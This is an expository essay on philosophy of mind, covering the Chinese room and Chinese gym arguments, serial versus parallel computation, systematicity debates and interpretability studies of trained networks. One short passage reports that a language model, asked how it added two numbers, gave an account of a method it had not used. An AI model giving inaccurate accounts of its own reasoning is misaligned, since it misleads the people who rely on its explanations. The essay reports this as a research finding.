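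Stevan Harnad, who defended Searle against the systems reply, also rejects Chalmers's step. In *The Causal Topography of Cognition* (2012), a commentary on the 1993 paper, he holds that a computer can simulate the causal structure of cognition but cannot implement it. Chalmers would say that simulating the structure amounts to implementing it when the simulation has the right internal organisation. He acknowledges that how a running program comes to have semantic content is still a substantial question, but adds that the same question arises for brains.

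### Whether a slow mind is still a mind

The magnet fails to light the room visibly because it moves too slowly, and some critics think the Chinese room fails to impress people for a similar reason. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued that Searle slows mental computation until people no longer think of it as understanding, just as the luminous room slows electromagnetic waves until people no longer see them as light. He thought it would be a mistake to conclude from either case that the fast process isn't really understanding or light.

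Dennett (1987), in *Fast Thinking*, goes further and argues that speed is "of the essence" for intelligence. A creature that cannot work out the relevant parts of a changing environment in time to protect itself is not intelligent in practice, however complex it is. On this account, the man with the rule book may lack something that a fast computer with the same program would have. Dennett accepts that programming could in principle give a thing a mind, but concludes that the right programs would probably run fast enough only on organic brains.

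The philosopher Tim Maudlin disagrees, arguing that extreme slowness doesn't rule out thinking or consciousness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supports him with an example. Meeting extraterrestrials who processed information a thousand times faster than humans would give people no reason to conclude that they don't understand their own languages.

Maudlin has the better case about understanding. Dennett's standard depends on the environment, so the same slow system could be hopeless in a jungle but competent at exchanging letters with people who live for millions of years. It would be strange if its words gained a meaning when it changed correspondents. Speed may well be necessary for coping with the world, but Searle asked about understanding Chinese, and he allows the man in the room as much time as he needs.

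Pinker's comparison is compatible with Maudlin's view, because a slow electromagnetic wave is still an electromagnetic wave. The comparison suggests that slowness hides understanding from observers but does not remove it. Chalmers, who takes the same position, imagines a room in which slips of paper stand for the neurons of a Chinese speaker. Someone watching the room greatly sped up would see the slips affecting one another just as the neurons do, but at normal speed an observer notices only a man shuffling paper.

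The analogy with light fails in one respect. A wave's frequency determines whether it is visible light, radio or something else, and physicists can explain why the retina responds to only some frequencies. A program specifies the order of its steps but not how long each one takes. If understanding required a certain speed, running the right program would not be enough, and strong AI would be false for a reason Searle never gave.

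### A lit room and an empty one

Maxwell's best reply to his opponent is that the dark room really is lit. The corresponding reply to Searle, known as the systems reply, is that the Chinese room really does understand Chinese. The Churchlands admire critics who say this but don't agree with them, so they cannot use the analogy in its most natural form. That form would require the Chinese room to contain understanding that the man fails to notice, like the light in the luminous room, and they think it contains none.

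The analogy would suit the Churchlands' view better if the man held the magnet still. A still magnet exerts a force but sends out no waves, so the room would be truly dark, even though light is electromagnetic. This would show only that some arrangements of electric and magnetic forces produce no light. In the same way, the Chinese room may be running the wrong program. This version fits everything the Churchlands say, but it doesn't help them against Searle's claim that the man could follow any program and learn no Chinese.

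The original analogy does undermine Searle's confidence that axiom 3 is a logical truth. His evidence is that anyone who tries to imagine the opposite runs into inconsistencies. Maxwell's opponent could have said the same about forces and luminance, and he would have been wrong. At most, the analogy shows that axiom 3 is unproved.

The luminous room argument gives no reason to think the axiom false. Suppose somebody in 1864 had claimed that sound, too, consists of electromagnetic waves, and a critic had pumped a magnet in a room and heard nothing. The theorist could have given the same defence as Maxwell, replying that the sound was there but too faint to hear, that his critics were begging the question, and that science should be left to investigate. His theory would still have been false.

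## The Chinese gym and the equivalence of serial and parallel machines

The Churchlands use the luminous room to defend classical AI. They defend neural networks separately, by arguing that the Chinese room argument doesn't apply to vector transformation. Searle replies by replacing the man in the room with a gym full of people who act as a neural network. He also argues that a serial computer, which performs one operation at a time, can compute anything a parallel machine can, so a parallel design can't be what makes a machine understand.

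### Five people as a neural network

Searle imagines a gym full of men who do the work of a network's units and connections. With the right adjustments, they give correct answers to Chinese questions. But the men speak only English, and Searle says the system as a whole has no way to learn what any Chinese word means.

Searle doesn't say how the men would do this. Copeland suggests they pass each other plastic tokens, green for a positive weight and red for a negative one, with more tokens for a larger weight. Five people could then act out the earlier network that detects when exactly one of two inputs is on.

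Two people play the inputs, and the others play hidden units A and B and the output unit. An input player who is on gives one green token to A and one to B. A turns on if he gets at least one token, and B turns on only if he gets two. If A is on, he gives the output player a green token, and if B is on, he gives the output player a red one. A red token cancels a green one, and the output player raises his hand if he has a green token left.

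If one input is on, only A turns on and the output player raises his hand. If both inputs are on, the output player gets one green token and one red, and keeps his hand down.

The five players together detect "exactly one", but none of them does so alone or needs to know what the network computes. Their ignorance doesn't show that understanding is different from computing, though Searle could say that it is.

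A larger gym could run NETtalk, the network that learned to pronounce English. It would need 18,629 people, one for each of the network's 309 units and 18,320 connections.

### The Churchlands' replies

The Churchlands find the gym less convincing than the room. They think it doesn't matter that no player understands Chinese, because a whole brain can understand English even though none of its neurons does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Cole had used a similar idea in 1984. He imagined that his own neurons were conscious and knew they were squirting chemicals at their neighbours. The neurons would wrongly find it implausible that together they produced someone who understands English.

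The Churchlands also object that one gymnasium is far too small. By their figures, simulating a human brain would take one person for each neuron and a "fleet-footed child" for each connection, or at least 10¹⁴ people, the population of more than 10,000 Earths. A gym with 300 people playing units would have about as many units as the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has neurons (302).

The numbers weaken the intuition Searle relies on, because readers who picture a hall full of people and see no understanding in it are picturing a system that nobody expected to understand anything. Size alone doesn't refute him, though. His argument requires only that the gym be possible in principle, and a network that answers Chinese questions might be much smaller than a brain.

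The Churchlands think a full-scale version, with every pathway copied from a human brain, might be a large, slow, oddly made but working brain. The natural assumption would then be that it thinks. They admit that it might not, because their theory of how brains work could be wrong, but they say Searle cannot know in advance that it wouldn't. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the inventor Ray Kurzweil thinks a hundred trillion people simulating a Chinese speaker's brain would certainly know Chinese. Roger Penrose draws the opposite conclusion from imagining a gym the size of India, an example he used to argue against the virtual mind reply.

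Searle accepts that a big enough gym might have mental features that its members lack. "That is, of course, a possibility," he writes, "but it has nothing to do with computation." One man with a rule book could do the same computation and understand nothing, so something other than the computation would have to explain any mind that emerged in the gym.

This is a large concession, because if a gym running a network might have a mind, the gym is not by itself an example of a network without one. Searle can then make only the narrower claim that the computation would not be enough to produce the mind, and he bases that claim on the equivalence of serial and parallel machines.

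### A stadium, a nation and some water pipes

Dneprov (1961) imagined a machine made of people before Searle did. In his Soviet science-fiction story *The Game*, 1,400 young mathematicians sit in a stadium and pass binary numbers to their neighbours for about four hours. They follow simple rules, such as adding their own number to the one they receive or passing on only its first four digits. The next day Professor Zarubin tells them that they translated a sentence from Portuguese, which none of them knows, into Russian. He concludes that machines can't think.

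One of the mathematicians objects that each of them had acted like a single neuron, and nobody claims that a single neuron has thoughts. Zarubin asks whether, in that case, the air had been full of "machine superthoughts", and the objector sits down. The Churchlands made the same objection 29 years later, and Zarubin's joke doesn't answer it.

A machine made of many people can still be serial, however. Zarubin had organised the mathematicians to work as the Ural, a Soviet serial computer, with the Georgian delegation as its memory. The last word of the translation came out garbled, apparently because one student had left early. In a gym running a network with distributed storage, one missing player would probably make little difference.

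The best-known forerunner was also a serial machine. In *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), Block imagined the people of China controlling an artificial human body by radio for an hour. Each citizen handles one entry in a machine table, which lists what to do for every combination of internal state and input. One citizen's whole job might be to watch for state G together with input 17, then send output 191 and change the state to M. Satellites display the current state to everyone. Only the citizen whose entry matches the current state and input does anything, so the billion people act one at a time. Later accounts, including the one in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, instead have each citizen play a neuron.

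Block was attacking functionalism, mainly its account of conscious experience. He thought there was good initial reason to doubt that the system had any mental states, especially feelings, although he admitted that such intuitions are "notoriously fallible". The philosopher Andy Clark accepts that a system organised in large units might lack conscious experience, but he thinks the organisation that matters is finer, at about the level of a neural network. On his view, doubts about Block's nation need not extend to a gym whose players copy neurons.

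A functionalist could also try to exclude all these systems by definition. Hilary Putnam had stipulated that nothing capable of feeling pain can be divided into parts that each have the organisation needed to feel pain, which would mean that a swarm of bees could not feel pain as a whole. Block considers this ad hoc. Cole's example of conscious neurons suggests why, since it would be strange if a brain stopped understanding English because its neurons turned out to have minds.

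Searle had already considered a brainlike machine in 1980. Some critics proposed a program that would copy the neuron firings in a Chinese speaker's brain, perhaps as many programs running in parallel. Searle replied by imagining a man who operates water pipes whose connections correspond to synapses. The man looks up which valves to turn until the Chinese answer comes out. Searle said that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. To anyone who thinks that the two together do, he replied that the man could in principle do all the "neuron firings" in his imagination.

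As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the pipes change the basis of Searle's argument. The man only turns valves, so his ignorance is little evidence about whether the system understands, and Searle has to rely on the intuition that plumbing can't understand anything. The gym has a similar weakness. In the original room, Searle could answer the systems reply by having the man memorise everything, but no single player contains the whole gym. If one player memorised everybody's instructions and carried them out alone, he would become a serial computer simulating the network. Searle therefore needs to show that such a simulation preserves everything that matters for understanding.

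### What the equivalence covers

Searle says that a serial machine can compute any function that a parallel machine can. The Churchlands can hardly object, since their own article opens with the work of Church and Turing, which implies this. For the small network above, a serial machine would compute and store A's output, then B's, and then use both to compute the final output.

Two machines are equivalent in this sense if they give the same outputs for the same inputs. A machine that looked up the answer in a table of the four possible cases would be equivalent to the "exactly one" network, though nothing in it would correspond to A or B. A serial machine that calculates each unit in turn is equivalent in a stronger sense, because it also produces the network's intermediate values. Searle argues from the weaker equivalence but needs the stronger one, because the man in the room has to be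 "doing the computations" that the network does. A man with a look-up table would give the same outputs without doing those computations.

Even a unit-by-unit simulation doesn't preserve timing. Suppose a brain-sized gym takes ten seconds for each round of token passing, ignoring the distances between players. If recognising an object takes about 100 rounds, as the speed of neurons suggests, the gym finishes in about 17 minutes. One man handling one connection a second would need over three million years for each round and more than 300 million years for the whole task.

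The simulation also changes the physical organisation. Players in the gym act on one another directly and at the same time, whereas in the simulation every influence passes through one man and his notes. The equivalence also assumes unlimited time and memory, which no real machine or person has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Sprevak among the critics who deny that every system, including Searle in the room, can run every program.

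Continuous values raise a further problem because a digital computer has to round them. The output of 0.622 in the earlier backpropagation example is really 0.62245…, with digits that never end. Rounding does little harm in a network like NETtalk, which worked well even after random changes to its weights. But a network with feedback reuses its own outputs, so small errors can grow.

### Siegelmann and Sontag on networks with feedback

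In *On the Computational Power of Neural Nets* (1995), Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved that networks with feedback, a fixed number of units, and rational numbers as weights can simulate any Turing machine. In their model, each unit's output equals its total input, limited to the range from 0 to 1. A network of 886 units can simulate a universal Turing machine.

Such a network can store a Turing machine's whole tape in the activations of a few units. It treats the tape on each side of the head as a stack of symbols, and only has to read, add or remove the top one. It can code a stack of 0s and 1s as a base-4 fraction, using the digit 1 for each 0 and 3 for each 1. A stack with a 1 on top and a 0 below it becomes 3/4 + 1/16, or 13/16.

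To read the top symbol, a unit multiplies the number by 4 and subtracts 2. Here the result is 1.25, so the unit outputs 1, matching the top symbol. If the top symbol were 0, the result would be negative and the unit would output 0. To remove the 1, another unit multiplies 13/16 by 4 and subtracts 3, which leaves 1/4, the code for a stack with a single 0.

A serial computer can do this arithmetic exactly, so networks with fractional weights compute the same functions as serial machines. The equivalence fails if weights can have unlimited precision. In *Analog Computation via Neural Networks* (1994), Siegelmann and Sontag showed that such networks can compute functions that no Turing machine can. A single weight may have infinitely many digits, which could encode the answers to infinitely many questions that no program can answer.

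Searle's statement of the equivalence is therefore too strong as mathematics, and so is Copeland's version, in which a serial computer with unlimited resources can simulate any connectionist network. This matters little for physical networks, because noise limits their precision. The extra power comes from a weight with infinitely many digits, not from parallelism, so a serial machine supplied with the same digits would have it too. Connectionists gain little from the result, since Searle could still ask why computing more functions should produce meaning.

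### From a simulation to the thing simulated

Copeland breaks the gym argument into two inferences. Searle infers from the players' not understanding Chinese that the simulation as a whole doesn't understand it, and then that the network it simulates doesn't either. The serial argument has a similar structure. The man can simulate a serial computer, which can simulate the network, so the man can simulate the network. Doing so doesn't make him understand Chinese, and Searle concludes that the network doesn't understand it either.

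Both arguments move from a part to the whole, as the original Chinese room argument did. But Copeland has a new objection that applies even if the gym as a whole understands nothing. Searle often warns that a simulation need not have the effects of the thing it simulates. In one of his examples, nobody expects to get wet in a pool of ping-pong balls that stand for water molecules. But staying dry among the balls is no evidence that water is dry, and the gym's failure to understand Chinese would likewise be no evidence that the real network doesn't understand it.

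Copeland accepts that this objection has a limit. If thinking is a computational process, then an exact simulation of thinking is thinking, just as a simulated addition is an addition. Anyone who believes that thinking is computational must therefore accept that if an exact simulation doesn't understand, neither does the original. So Copeland denies that a gym could simulate the network exactly. A network able to converse in Chinese might have as many as 10¹⁵ connections, and people with pockets full of tokens couldn't reproduce it. If the thought experiment assumes that they can, it describes a world so unlike the real one that he has no firm intuitions about it.

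Jerry Fodor set an even stricter standard in 1991. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that a system runs a program only if its symbols cause their effects directly, with no people in between. By that standard, neither the room nor the gym runs a program. Searle called this perhaps the most desperate of all the criticisms and complained that Fodor gave no argument for it. It is hard to see why relaying signals through people should disqualify the gym if relaying them through living cells doesn't disqualify a brain.

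Copeland's point about exactness works better against the gym than against the serial computer. Most connectionist models of 1990, including NETtalk, existed only as programs on serial machines, so there was no separate network for the programs to simulate inexactly. If such a model understood anything, it did so while running on a serial computer, and a man working through the same arithmetic would be running it too. Its supporters would then have to rely on the systems reply and say that the man's ignorance doesn't matter.

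Copeland may also be attacking a stronger conclusion than Searle's. He thinks either argument, if it worked, would show that no connectionist network can understand. But Searle says only that a network doesn't understand "solely by virtue of doing the computations", and he allows that a large one might have a mind for some other reason. On this reading, the man is a counterexample to the claim that the computations are enough. Only people who make that claim must accept the inference from an exact simulation to the original, and they can still object that the man's ignorance doesn't show that the simulation lacks understanding.

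Stevan Harnad, who defends Searle's original argument, compares a real parallel network with a computer that simulates it serially and with Searle carrying out the simulation by hand, where all three give the same Chinese answers. If Searle's ignorance of Chinese shows that the simulation doesn't understand, then anyone who thinks the real network does must point to something physical that the simulation lacks. That might be parallelism, but then understanding would depend on the hardware and not just on the computation, contrary to strong AI.

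The Churchlands never endorsed strong AI, so they could accept that result. But given their view of the slow, full-scale gym, they can't say the missing property is speed. They would have to explain why it matters that many units act at once, if one man can produce the same values in sequence. Otherwise they would have to accept that a serial simulation could understand too, and Searle could then offer to run that simulation in his room.

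## Whether neural networks run programs

Searle's offer to run a network's simulation by hand matters only if the simulation and the network do the same thing. He assumes they do, because he counts a network's arithmetic as a program. The Churchlands say that applying rules is not the basic way networks work. These claims conflict less than they seem to, because people use "running a program" to mean at least three things.

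### What running a program can mean

Sometimes "runs a program" means only that a program could simulate the system. A forecasting program can simulate a hurricane, but that is no reason to think the hurricane runs a program.

In a much stricter sense, a system runs a program if it stores instructions, reads them and carries them out. A desktop computer fetches coded instructions one after another, and changing the code changes what the machine does. The man in the Chinese room does the same with his rule book.

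People also use the phrase when rules correctly describe what a system does, whether or not the system stores them. Kepler's laws, for example, describe how planets move, though planets don't store the laws. Such rules may describe only a system's inputs and outputs, or also the steps in between.

NETtalk, the network that learned to pronounce English, fits all three senses to some extent. A C program simulated it, and the computer running that program executed stored instructions for multiplying, adding and adjusting weights. None of these instructions concerned English spelling. Rules also described each unit's arithmetic exactly, but that does not settle whether any rules about letters and sounds described the trained network equally well.

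Searle's argument requires only that a network work through formal steps that a person could carry out without knowing what they are about, whether or not the network stores instructions. The arithmetic each unit performs fits that description. His critics therefore do better to ask whether anything at the level of those steps was ever supposed to have a meaning.

### A level below concepts

Smolensky (1988) gave the fullest early account of such a level in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*. He accepted part of the comparison with programs, writing that connection strengths play the role of a conventional computer's program and that many networks program themselves by learning. But he called the question of which kind of machine suits the mind's programs a "nonissue", since each kind can simulate the other. He wanted to know whether a complete and exact account of thinking can use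 the concepts people think with, or has to be given at a level below them.

Smolensky grants that people sometimes follow rules one step at a time, as when a physics student works through a textbook procedure, and that an ordinary program models this well. Symbolic AI assumed that an expert who simply sees the answer unconsciously follows similar rules about the same concepts. Smolensky proposes instead that intuition comes from a network that represents concepts as distributed patterns of activation, which change according to numerical equations. The exact laws apply to the network's units, and rules about concepts can describe the network only incompletely, informally or approximately. This computation is subsymbolic because its basic elements are smaller than anything that stands for a concept.

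A subsymbolic network doesn't become symbolic when it runs on an ordinary computer, because the symbols in the simulating program stand for activations and weights. Somebody could also translate a conventional AI program into a network's weights, but that network would not be subsymbolic, because rules about concepts would still describe it exactly. Smolensky says his research programme would have failed if minds turned out to work like that.

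He illustrates the idea with a network that he and a colleague built to answer questions about one electrical circuit, such as what happens to the voltages if a certain resistance goes up. Some units represent whether each quantity rises, falls or stays the same. Others represent combinations of changes that the laws of circuits allow. Ohm's law, voltage = current × resistance, allows 13 of the 27 combinations for its three quantities. For example, the voltage can stay the same if the resistance rises and the current falls, but not if both rise. No single unit contains the law. Each connection pushes the network towards the permitted combinations, and the network tends to settle into the state that fits them best overall.

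The units change their values hundreds of times before the network settles. These small changes add up to a series of larger decisions, in essentially the same order as the steps of a symbolic program for the task. Given a well-posed problem and unlimited time, the network always reaches the right answer, as if it had the circuit laws written inside it. Given contradictory information, it breaks the laws as little as it can, whereas a strict logical system could deduce anything from a contradiction. Smolensky compares the circuit laws to Newton's mechanics and the equations for the units to quantum mechanics. Newton's laws are excellent approximations in the right conditions, but the underlying physics is different in kind.

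The circuit network illustrates the hypothesis better than it supports it, because its designers built the knowledge in by hand. Smolensky thought that substantial empirical assessment was probably at least a decade away. Even McCarthy, a founder of symbolic AI, wrote in a draft commentary, *Epistemological Challenges for Connectionism* (1987), that a level between symbols and neurons was plausible enough to be worth exploring.

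Smolensky also describes how a network could run a program in the strict sense. A network that had mastered language could store an instruction as a pattern of activity. When the situation matched the instruction's condition, the network would retrieve the whole pattern and carry out the action it describes. With practice, its connections would produce the answer directly, before it had time to retrieve the instruction. Connectionists couldn't build such a network in 1988, but the proposal shows that a network that works by connection weights can also read instructions.

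### Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma

In the same year, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn also attacked connectionism. Unlike Searle, they believed that thinking is symbol manipulation, and they objected that networks either fail to manipulate symbols or do nothing more than that.

Fodor and Pylyshyn started by observing that anyone who can think "John loves Mary" can also think "Mary loves John", a property they called systematicity. Symbolic theories explain it easily. If a thought consists of separate symbols for John, Mary and loving, arranged in a structure, then a mind that can build one arrangement can build the other in the same way. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) explain in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* that the same structure accounts for systematic reasoning. A symbolic system can infer "Someone introduced Bill to Claire" from "Ann introduced Bill to Claire"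 by replacing one part, and it can replace the other names in the same way.

A network need not have such parts. It might have one unit for "John as the lover" and another for "Mary as the loved one". Fodor and Pylyshyn pointed out that the unit for "Mary as the loved one" has nothing in common with a unit for "Mary as the lover" except the labels people give them. A network could easily have one and lack the other.

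They accepted that a network can behave systematically, but asked what explains the behaviour. Goodale and Mascarenhas imagine a language with only four sentences, *aRa*, *aRb*, *bRa* and *bRb*. A network could store them as a list, but the list wouldn't explain why every speaker knows all four and never just three. Connectionists therefore face a dilemma. Networks without symbolic structure leave systematicity unexplained, while networks with it are merely hardware for a symbol system, and it is the symbol system that explains the systematicity.

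The Churchlands face an objection whether or not a neural network implements a symbol system. If it does, Searle can apply his original argument to the symbols. If it doesn't, Fodor and Pylyshyn will say that it cannot explain human thought.

The symbolic explanation is incomplete, however, because a designer could write a symbolic grammar in which John can be the lover but never the loved one. Goodale and Mascarenhas acknowledge this, but reply that such a grammar would be strictly more complex, so symbolic systems are systematic by default. Systematicity is then the simplest outcome for a symbolic mind, though not an inevitable one.

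### Binding words to positions

Smolensky agreed that systematicity comes almost automatically in symbolic systems but takes extra work to build into networks. His solution uses tensor products. The tensor product of two vectors is the list of numbers you get by multiplying each number in one by each number in the other.

Suppose a network represents "house" as the vector (1, 2) and "boat" as (3, 1). Their sum is (4, 3) for both "house boat" and "boat house", so it doesn't record which word came first. To keep track of order, the network also has a vector for each position, say (1, 1) for the first and (1, −1) for the second. It multiplies each word's vector by the vector for its position and adds the results.

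| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "house" in first position | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| "boat" in second position | 3 | −3 | 1 | −1 |
| **"house boat"** | 4 | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| "boat" in first position | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| "house" in second position | 1 | −1 | 2 | −2 |
| **"boat house"** | 4 | 2 | 3 | −1 |

The network can recover the first word of "house boat" by averaging units 1 and 2, which gives 1, and units 3 and 4, which gives 2. The result is (1, 2), or "house". Half the difference within each pair gives (3, 1), or "boat". Both calculations are weighted sums, so an ordinary layer of connections can do them.

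No unit stands for a word or a position, and both words affect all four units. Yet a network that represents "house boat" in this way can also represent "boat house", because both phrases use the same word and position vectors. If vectors for "lover" and "loved one" replace the position vectors, a network that can represent "John loves Mary" can also represent "Mary loves John".

Averaging recovers the words exactly because the two position vectors are at right angles. If the second were (1, −0.8), the same averaging would give (1.3, 2.1) for the first word, which is "house" plus a tenth of "boat". Different weights would remove the error in this case. But with three or more positions and only two numbers for each, no weights could always separate the words, so the network would follow rules about words only approximately.

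Fodor and Brian McLaughlin rejected this solution in 1990. They argued that in a symbolic system the symbol for "house" is physically present whenever the phrase is, so it can affect what happens next. An analyst can calculate "house" from the four activations in the tensor product, but it isn't one of them, so they held that it causes nothing. They also objected that a network doesn't have to use tensor products.

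In their point about causes, they underrate what such a network can do. If it reverses the signs of units 2 and 4, it turns "house boat" into "boat house", and the same operation swaps any other two words. The network responds to the structure of the phrase without first separating it into words. The second objection is harder to answer, because Smolensky chose the scheme for giving the right result. To explain human systematicity, he would also have to say why brains use something like it.

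### Computing on items that mean nothing

Even a systematic network does only arithmetic, and Searle calls that syntax. Chalmers responds that "symbol" can mean either an item on which a system computes or an item that represents something. The same items do both in a symbolic program, but not in a network with distributed representations. A programmer could rename the token ELEPHANT as APPLE throughout a LISP program, and the program would work as before, because nothing about the token itself connects it with elephants.

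Connectionists can agree if Searle says that manipulating a network's units can't give them meaning, because they never claimed that the units have any. The patterns that do represent things differ from LISP tokens because their internal structure matters. Swapping the patterns for "elephant" and "dog" stops the network from working properly, and changing the weights to compensate disturbs its other representations.

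A network with one unit for each concept is symbolic by Chalmers's definition, so NETtalk, which used single units for letters and distributed patterns for sounds, was partly symbolic. Chalmers also dismisses an argument the Churchlands used, that Searle's reasoning applies only to symbol manipulators. He says this argument relies on the ambiguity of "symbol", because Searle's target is formal computation of any kind.

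Chalmers argues that a program always handles the bits in a symbol such as ELEPHANT together, as an arbitrary label, whereas each unit in a distributed pattern has effects of its own. This is his reply to defenders of symbolic AI who might object that ELEPHANT is also a pattern, made of bits. He adds that a system isn't subsymbolic if its work can be redescribed as symbol manipulation at a higher level. His defence of networks therefore fails for any network that merely implements a symbol system, as Fodor and Pylyshyn thought successful ones would.

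The contrast between patterns and labels is also less sharp than Chalmers suggests. Anyone can renumber a network's hidden units, along with their connections, without changing its behaviour. The three NETtalk networks grouped letter-sound pairs in the same way but had different weights. The structure that can't be changed arbitrarily is therefore in the relations among patterns. Symbolic tokens also have relations to one another, and Chalmers concedes that they might get their meaning from these. He considers this the most promising reply for symbolic AI.

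Chalmers expects Searle to reply that arithmetic on activations is still formal, and that because syntax is never sufficient for semantics, a network has no semantics at any level. Chalmers answers that, by the same argument, brains would have no semantics either. Neurons obey physical laws and respond to signals without regard to their meaning, so at a low enough level the brain is a syntactic device too. Since brains do have meaningful states, he concludes that axiom 3 is false as it stands. He suggests a narrower principle instead, that syntax at one level is never sufficient for semantics at the same level. This could still count against Schank's story program, but not against distributed networks.

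The brain is a doubtful counterexample to Searle's axiom that syntax by itself is insufficient for meaning. Physical laws describe what the brain does without its running a program in any stricter sense. Since a brain has more than syntax, Searle can agree that it obeys such laws and still insist that its meanings come from its physical powers rather than from the formal pattern.

The narrower principle does weaken the intuition behind the axiom. It seems obvious that shuffling labels can't give them meaning, but much less obvious that arithmetic on a great many meaningless numbers can't produce patterns that mean something. Connectionists would expect Searle to find no meaning in the numbers if he worked through a network's calculations. Chalmers admits that it is a mystery how meaning could emerge from such processes, but says the same is true of brains.

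### Which networks compute

In *Some Neural Networks Compute, Others Don't* (2008), Piccinini argued that the answer depends on the network. He defines computing, in the computer scientist's sense, as producing strings of digits from other strings of digits according to a general rule. Ordinary computers are very large networks of logic gates, so some networks compute in the classical way, through a series of simple operations on digits. Others compute in a non-classical way, turning digits into digits without such a series. Still others don't work on digits at all, so by this definition they don't compute. Piccinini thinks brains may well be among them.

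If he is right about brains, a machine that copied them in continuously varying hardware would not be computing in his sense, and an argument about computer programs would not directly apply to it. But the argument would apply to a digital simulation of that machine, and nearly all artificial neural networks run on digital computers.

Copeland doubts that anyone can draw a sharp line around symbolic computation. He treats it as a family-resemblance concept, one whose instances have overlapping similarities but no single defining feature. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's standard example is "game". Clear cases of symbolic computation include testing whether two logical formulas have the same form, replacing a variable in a formula with a constant, and shifting a string of bits by one place. Copeland judges other systems by how closely they resemble these. A network whose parts carry out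 the basic operations of a serial computer is plainly symbolic. Most networks instead settle into a state that suits their input, a process he compares to molten metal cooling into a lump.

By this test, the tensor product network falls in between. It can swap any two words, as a symbolic rule would, but it does so by changing the signs of activations. This unclear status is a bigger problem for the Churchlands than for Searle, because their argument depends on networks falling clearly outside symbol manipulation, while his depends only on the networks' operations being formal.

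### Algorithms found in trained networks

Researchers can measure and alter every activation in an artificial network, so they can now apply Pinker and Prince's test for hidden rules in some detail by comparing the network's states with the steps of an algorithm.

One of the clearest cases comes from *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, published in 2023 by Neel Nanda and colleagues. They trained a small transformer to add numbers modulo 113, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 gives 2, and here the clock has 113 hours. The network trained on about 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It first memorised those, and only much later learned to answer the rest.

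The network had learned to add by turning numbers into angles. On a 12-hour clock each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 is 270 degrees and 5 is 150. Together they make 420, which is 60 degrees past a full turn, or 2 o'clock. The network represented its numbers by the sines and cosines of such angles and combined them according to the identity:

cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*

The network used five such clocks at once, each turning at a different rate, and the correct answer was the one on which all five agreed. A formula based on this procedure accounted for about 95% of the variation in the network's outputs. Performance collapsed when the researchers removed the components for those five rates, but not when they removed the components for other rates.

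Nobody wrote this algorithm, and the network stores no instruction to add angles, but the algorithm describes the network's intermediate steps as well as its answers. Rumelhart and McClelland's comparison with a honeycomb, whose regular shape follows a rule that the wax doesn't contain, is therefore incomplete for this network. The network is also a poor example of classical symbol manipulation, because it works with continuously varying quantities. A network can evidently follow an algorithm without being the kind of symbol system Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind.

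Language models are far larger transformers and are harder to interpret. In their review *Understanding Large Language Models*, Keller and Eisenmann (2026) note that nothing in the design or training of these models explicitly encourages them to represent or manipulate symbols, but they report that researchers have found circuits in the models that support multi-step symbolic reasoning.

The evidence on arithmetic is mixed. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the total, while another used the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Combining the two gave 95. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described the school method of adding the units and carrying the one, so its ability to state that rule was not evidence that it had used the rule.

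In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues concluded that several other language models add using a "bag of heuristics", in which many neurons each respond to a simple pattern, such as a result within a certain range. Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark studied some of the same models in 2025 and found evidence of the method that adds angles. A group of neurons that each respond to a simple pattern could together approximate an addition of angles, so the two accounts may partly describe the same process at different levels, which is how Smolensky expected units and rules to be related.

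### Programs compiled into weights

A programmer can also put an algorithm into a network deliberately. In 2023 David Lindner and colleagues at Google DeepMind published Tracr, a compiler that translates short programs into the weights of a transformer without training. One of their programs computes, at each position in a text, what fraction of the characters so far are x's. For "x a c x" the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The compiled network marks each x with a 1 and every other character with a 0. An attention layer, which lets each position draw on earlier ones, then averages the marks up to and including that position.

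This network runs a program much as a circuit built for one task does. Its components correspond to the steps of the original program, although it never reads an instruction. It is also a case of what Fodor and Pylyshyn called implementation, so it shows that a transformer can be hardware for a symbolic program. It gives little reason to think that trained transformers usually implement such programs, because training tends to produce much less orderly weights than a compiler does.

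### Tests of systematicity

Researchers have mostly tested systematicity by teaching networks small invented languages. In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained recurrent networks to turn commands such as "walk twice" into sequences of actions. When they held out random commands from training, their best network got 99.8% of them right. In another test, the training commands included "jump" almost only by itself, but other verbs in many combinations. The networks then got at most 1.2% of the longer commands with "jump" right. People who know what "jump" and "walk twice" mean have no trouble with "jump twice".

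In 2023 Lake and Baroni reported in *Nature* that a new way of training had met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. According to Goodale and Mascarenhas, Lake and Baroni trained a transformer on many miniature languages, each with four words for coloured discs and three words for operations on them. For every item, the network received a few phrases with their translations and had to translate a new phrase. One colour word appeared in the examples only by itself, so the network had to combine it with the operations for the first time. Lake and Baroni reported that their best network was perfectly systematic on this test. GPT-4, a general language model, scored 58%.

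Goodale and Mascarenhas tested that network again, keeping the example phrases and changing only the phrase it had to translate. They tried 100 new phrases, each with every possible assignment of words to colours. The network was always right for 51 phrases, sometimes right for 24, and never right for 25.

The network often got phrases of the form "red surround blue after blue thrice" wrong, where blue is the new colour. "Red surround blue" means red, blue, red, and "blue thrice" means three blues. "After" puts whatever follows it first, so the answer is blue, blue, blue, red, blue, red. The network gave this answer in 46% of trials, or 64% if the researchers shuffled the order of the examples. These scores rise to 70% and 86% if the answer from a different way of grouping the words also counts as correct. The network did not have this trouble with "blue surround blue after blue thrice".

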